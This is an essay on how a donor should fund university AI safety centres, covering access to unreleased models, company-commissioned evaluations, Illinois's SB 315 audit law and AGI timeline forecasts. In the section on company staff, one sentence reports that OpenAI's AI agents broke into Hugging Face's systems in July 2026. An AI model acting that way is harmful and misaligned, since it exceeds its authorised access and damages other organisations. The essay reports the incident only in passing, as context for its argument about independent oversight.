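Governments kept weapons data secret in 1984, but the physics was public. Anyone with the right training could work out how much power an orbiting laser would need, so Stanford's scholars could assess the Strategic Defense Initiative without the Pentagon's help. Some scholars, such as Ashton Carter, also knew the secrets from working in government.

A university researcher today can use a released AI model like any other customer, and can examine the inner workings of models whose developers publish the weights. The most capable models are harder to access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, finished training between July and October 2026 and was already using in its research. The companies also hold the training data and most of the computing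 power. No theory lets an outsider calculate what an unreleased model will do, the way a physicist could calculate the laser's power.

Companies do invite some outsiders in. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Nobody could have established this from public information.

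The public can't check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details could show other developers how to go faster. Governments have long given the same kind of reason for keeping weapons designs secret, and it is a fair one. But secrecy is still a serious obstacle for scholars, whose careers depend on publishing evidence that others can test.

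A center can do good work on published models, especially on questions that take years and need several disciplines. But some dangerous behavior may appear only in models it can't access, and universities have worse access to what they study than they did in 1984.

### Competition from the companies

A young nuclear expert in the 1980s could work for a university, a think tank, a weapons laboratory or the government. MacArthur could count a fellow who joined the Pentagon as a success, because governments make arms control policy. In AI, the centers' main competitors for staff are the companies they want to study.

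Those companies pay experienced researchers far more than universities do, often partly in shares. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest offering ever. A fellowship that pays an academic salary can't match that pay. A donor who pays to train technical researchers at a university may therefore be paying to train company staff. Some of them will do valuable safety work, but the companies could have paid for their training.

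Some people would still rather study the companies than join them, and a center gives them somewhere to do it. Working at a company also carries risks for a safety researcher. OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The three later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to give evaluators access. The dismissals may have had other causes, but a tenured professor could voice the same concern at much less risk.

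### Independence and the right to publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the sensible standard that evaluators should have expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It depends on these companies more for access than for financial support, since a company could decline to invite a harsh critic back.

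METR still disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see unreleased versions of models, source code and training data. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses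 which staff they may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Universities can suit independent evaluators because tenure protects professors and many universities defend the right to publish. But a university center probably can't have both complete freedom to publish and the best access to AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both insist on removing confidential information, so a center that refused any contract limiting its right to publish, as one at Harvard did in the 1960s, would probably have to work entirely from outside the companies.

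Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial solution. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then at least learn what the evaluators could not examine, and scholars who haven't signed an agreement can criticize both the company and the evaluator.

### Who needs the advice

In November 1991 the head of one foundation brought three scholars to meet two senators and so helped change American policy toward the Soviet arsenal. No two senators have comparable influence over AI. Several companies make the most important decisions in private, and state legislatures have acted faster than Congress.

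California and New York passed laws regulating the largest AI developers in 2025. Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national framework, because they apply to any large developer whose models are available in those states. A scholar who improves one state's bill may therefore affect the whole industry. State legislatures also tend to have fewer expert staff than Congress, so good advice from a university could matter more to them.

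But the companies are already advising those legislators. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. A center in Washington may know nobody in Springfield, and it can't build in every state capital the kind of long relationship that Carter's colleagues had with Nunn.

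Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called many of the bill's requirements modest for such a powerful technology. One comment to a reporter is not influence on a law, but legislators who hear mainly from companies and campaigners have some use for an outside view like his. On this condition, the case for a policy center is stronger than it was in 1984, provided the center works with the states.

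### Dependence on one donor

Nuclear scholars who fell out with MacArthur could still seek funding from Ford or Carnegie, but the three best-known AI safety centers all relied heavily on Open Philanthropy.

A second large donor would therefore contribute more than money, because a center could then disagree with the first donor. The concentration of funding also makes a new center a risky investment, since several centers could close at once if one foundation changed its mind.

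Anthropic's share offering may produce new donors among its staff. They would add money but not much independence, because their fortunes would depend on a company that the centers are supposed to study. A fall in AI shares would also hurt many of them at once, as the fall in technology stocks hurt donors to nuclear work in 2001.

### A doctorate that ends in 2032

A doctoral student whom MacArthur funded in 1985 would have finished in about 1990, a year before the Nunn-Lugar law. The Soviet Union collapsed soon after the law passed. Part of what the student had learned about superpower negotiations no longer applied, but the rest became more useful because someone had to help secure Soviet weapons. A student who starts in 2027 and also takes five years will finish in 2032.

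Forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do by then. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. An AI company reaches it when it would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

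An earlier update from the AI Futures Project, in August 2026, included Brendan Halstead's forecast for an easier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

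| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate | Position relative to 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 | about five years before |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | probably before |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | 7, 18 and 33 years after |

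Part of the gap comes from different definitions. An AI could replace researchers at one company long before it outperformed lawyers and accountants everywhere. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Accounting for that lowers the chance of AGI by 2039 to about 20 percent.

Neither forecast is a safe basis for a plan. The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and three months later the whole group settled on 2027, mainly because of METR's report. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times instead of 2. Its estimate was only 1.4 times when it included models from every developer.

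Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts of fast progress imply, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

The institute's panel expected AI to reach 80 percent success on software tasks of about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. The panel also answered before METR's work at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews several groups of forecasters and finds that all of them now expect AGI sooner than they used to, and that none looks especially reliable.

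A donor who gives the fast and slow views equal weight should discount the value of a doctorate by perhaps half. Doctoral students also do useful research before they graduate. Shorter training loses much less value, because a scholar who began a two-year fellowship like the SSRC's in 2027 would finish in 2029.

### Training people when AI does research

Speed matters less if AI will soon do the research anyway. In informal self-reports to METR, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said that AI made them about twelve times as productive on average. Since the company's models were improving only twice as fast, either the staff exaggerated or something other than their output limited progress. METR found that people still directed the work and that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

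The skills that seem hardest to automate, such as research taste (the ability to tell which experiments are worth running), may not stay hard to automate. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks whose answers a researcher could verify. If that holds up, the need for people will fall first in safety research that can be clearly scored.

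Checking a company's conduct seems harder to automate. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' findings were often wrong or overconfident. AI let a tiny team attempt a large job, but its members needed the expertise to catch the agents' mistakes.

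Policy analysis falls between the two. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if one party won. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the best human forecasters were still better at these in late 2026. Most policy advice answers a conditional question, because a legislator wants to know what a law would change.

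For now, AI probably makes a trained person more valuable, because one evaluator can examine as much as a large team once did. That value could fall suddenly if AI became able to do the whole job. Even then, a regulator would have good reason to want a person outside the company to check the results, especially if the company's own model had produced them.

### What auditors will need under SB 315

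Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of AI developers. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 1, 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether these companies follow their published safety frameworks. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) adds that each framework must explain how the company uses independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks.

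Under the law, each company writes its own framework, so it could pass an audit by making promises that are easy to keep. The attorney general can seek at most $3 million per violation, which is only 0.6 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the strictest requirements.

It is also unclear who will do the audits. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, pointed to small specialist firms and large accounting firms. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards or certifications. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) presents the law as describing a profession that does not exist. Didech and TechNet may both be right. Accounting firms can audit a company and specialist firms can test a model, but there is no agreement yet on what a company must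 do to pass.

Independent experts could help write those standards, train auditors, join audit teams and help the state understand the results. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will receive full audit reports, while the public gets redacted summaries. Hunton's summary could mean that officials also get redacted versions, which would leave the state's advisers with less to examine.

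Universities are well suited to setting standards and teaching, but poorly suited to conducting audits, because audits must be done every year whether or not they interest scholars, and much of what auditors learn must stay confidential. A center also can't wait for new doctoral students to graduate. Someone who starts a one-year fellowship in January 2027 could be ready when the requirement takes effect, while a doctoral student who starts that year would miss the first four annual audits.

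These assessments need not involve many people. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years. If five developers each had one assessment of that size every year, the evaluators would need about ten full-time staff. Larger audits would need more, but the field is shorter of experienced people than of graduates.

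### Two ways to divide $25 million

Suppose a donor has $25 million, the sum MacArthur announced in 1985. After inflation it buys only about a third as much now. University centers deserve very different shares of it for different kinds of work:

- **Technical research:** They can study published models and long-term questions, but companies and nonprofits with access are better placed to study the newest systems.
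- **Policy analysis:** This is their best use, because it needs several disciplines and little secret data.
- **Training:** They are good at it, but a doctorate makes sense only if human researchers will still matter in the 2030s.
- **Independent evaluation:** They can develop methods and teach evaluators, while nonprofits do the work inside companies.

In the short timeline below, AI can replace most researchers by about the end of 2028, so the donor spends everything by then. In the long timeline, this takes until at least 2040, and the donor spreads its spending over about ten years.

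| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | $12 million: 20 evaluators for two years | $4.5 million: 15 person-years on methods and standards |
| Policy analysis | $5 million: ten analysts for two years | $5 million: one endowed post |
| Technical research | $4.5 million: grants and computing for existing groups | $6.5 million: four new faculty posts for five years each |
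| Training | $3.5 million: 20 one-year fellowships | $9 million: 20 five-year doctorates |

The yearly costs are $300,000 for an evaluator, $250,000 for an analyst, $175,000 for a fellow, $90,000 for a doctoral student and $325,000 for a faculty post with some research money. The fellow's cost is the middle of Stanford's 2014 range, adjusted for inflation, and the endowed post costs what Stanton paid for MIT's chair. The other figures are round guesses. The table leaves out future inflation and investment income, and its figures are based on companies giving evaluators free access to their models.

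If centers handled the policy analysis and fellowships, they would get about a third of the money on the short timeline. On the long timeline, they could get more than four-fifths, which is everything except the evaluation work. The evaluators' cost is the least certain assumption. If it took $600,000 a year to keep each evaluator from joining an AI company, $12 million would pay for ten instead of twenty.

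A donor who can't choose between the timelines could fund the short plan first, spending $12.5 million through 2028. If human researchers still mattered then, the other $12.5 million would pay for 20 doctorates and two of the faculty posts. Students who started in 2029 would finish in 2034, two years later than if the donor had begun with them, and some good candidates would have chosen other careers. But if the donor promised the money to doctoral students in 2027, it could not spend that money on evaluators in 2028.
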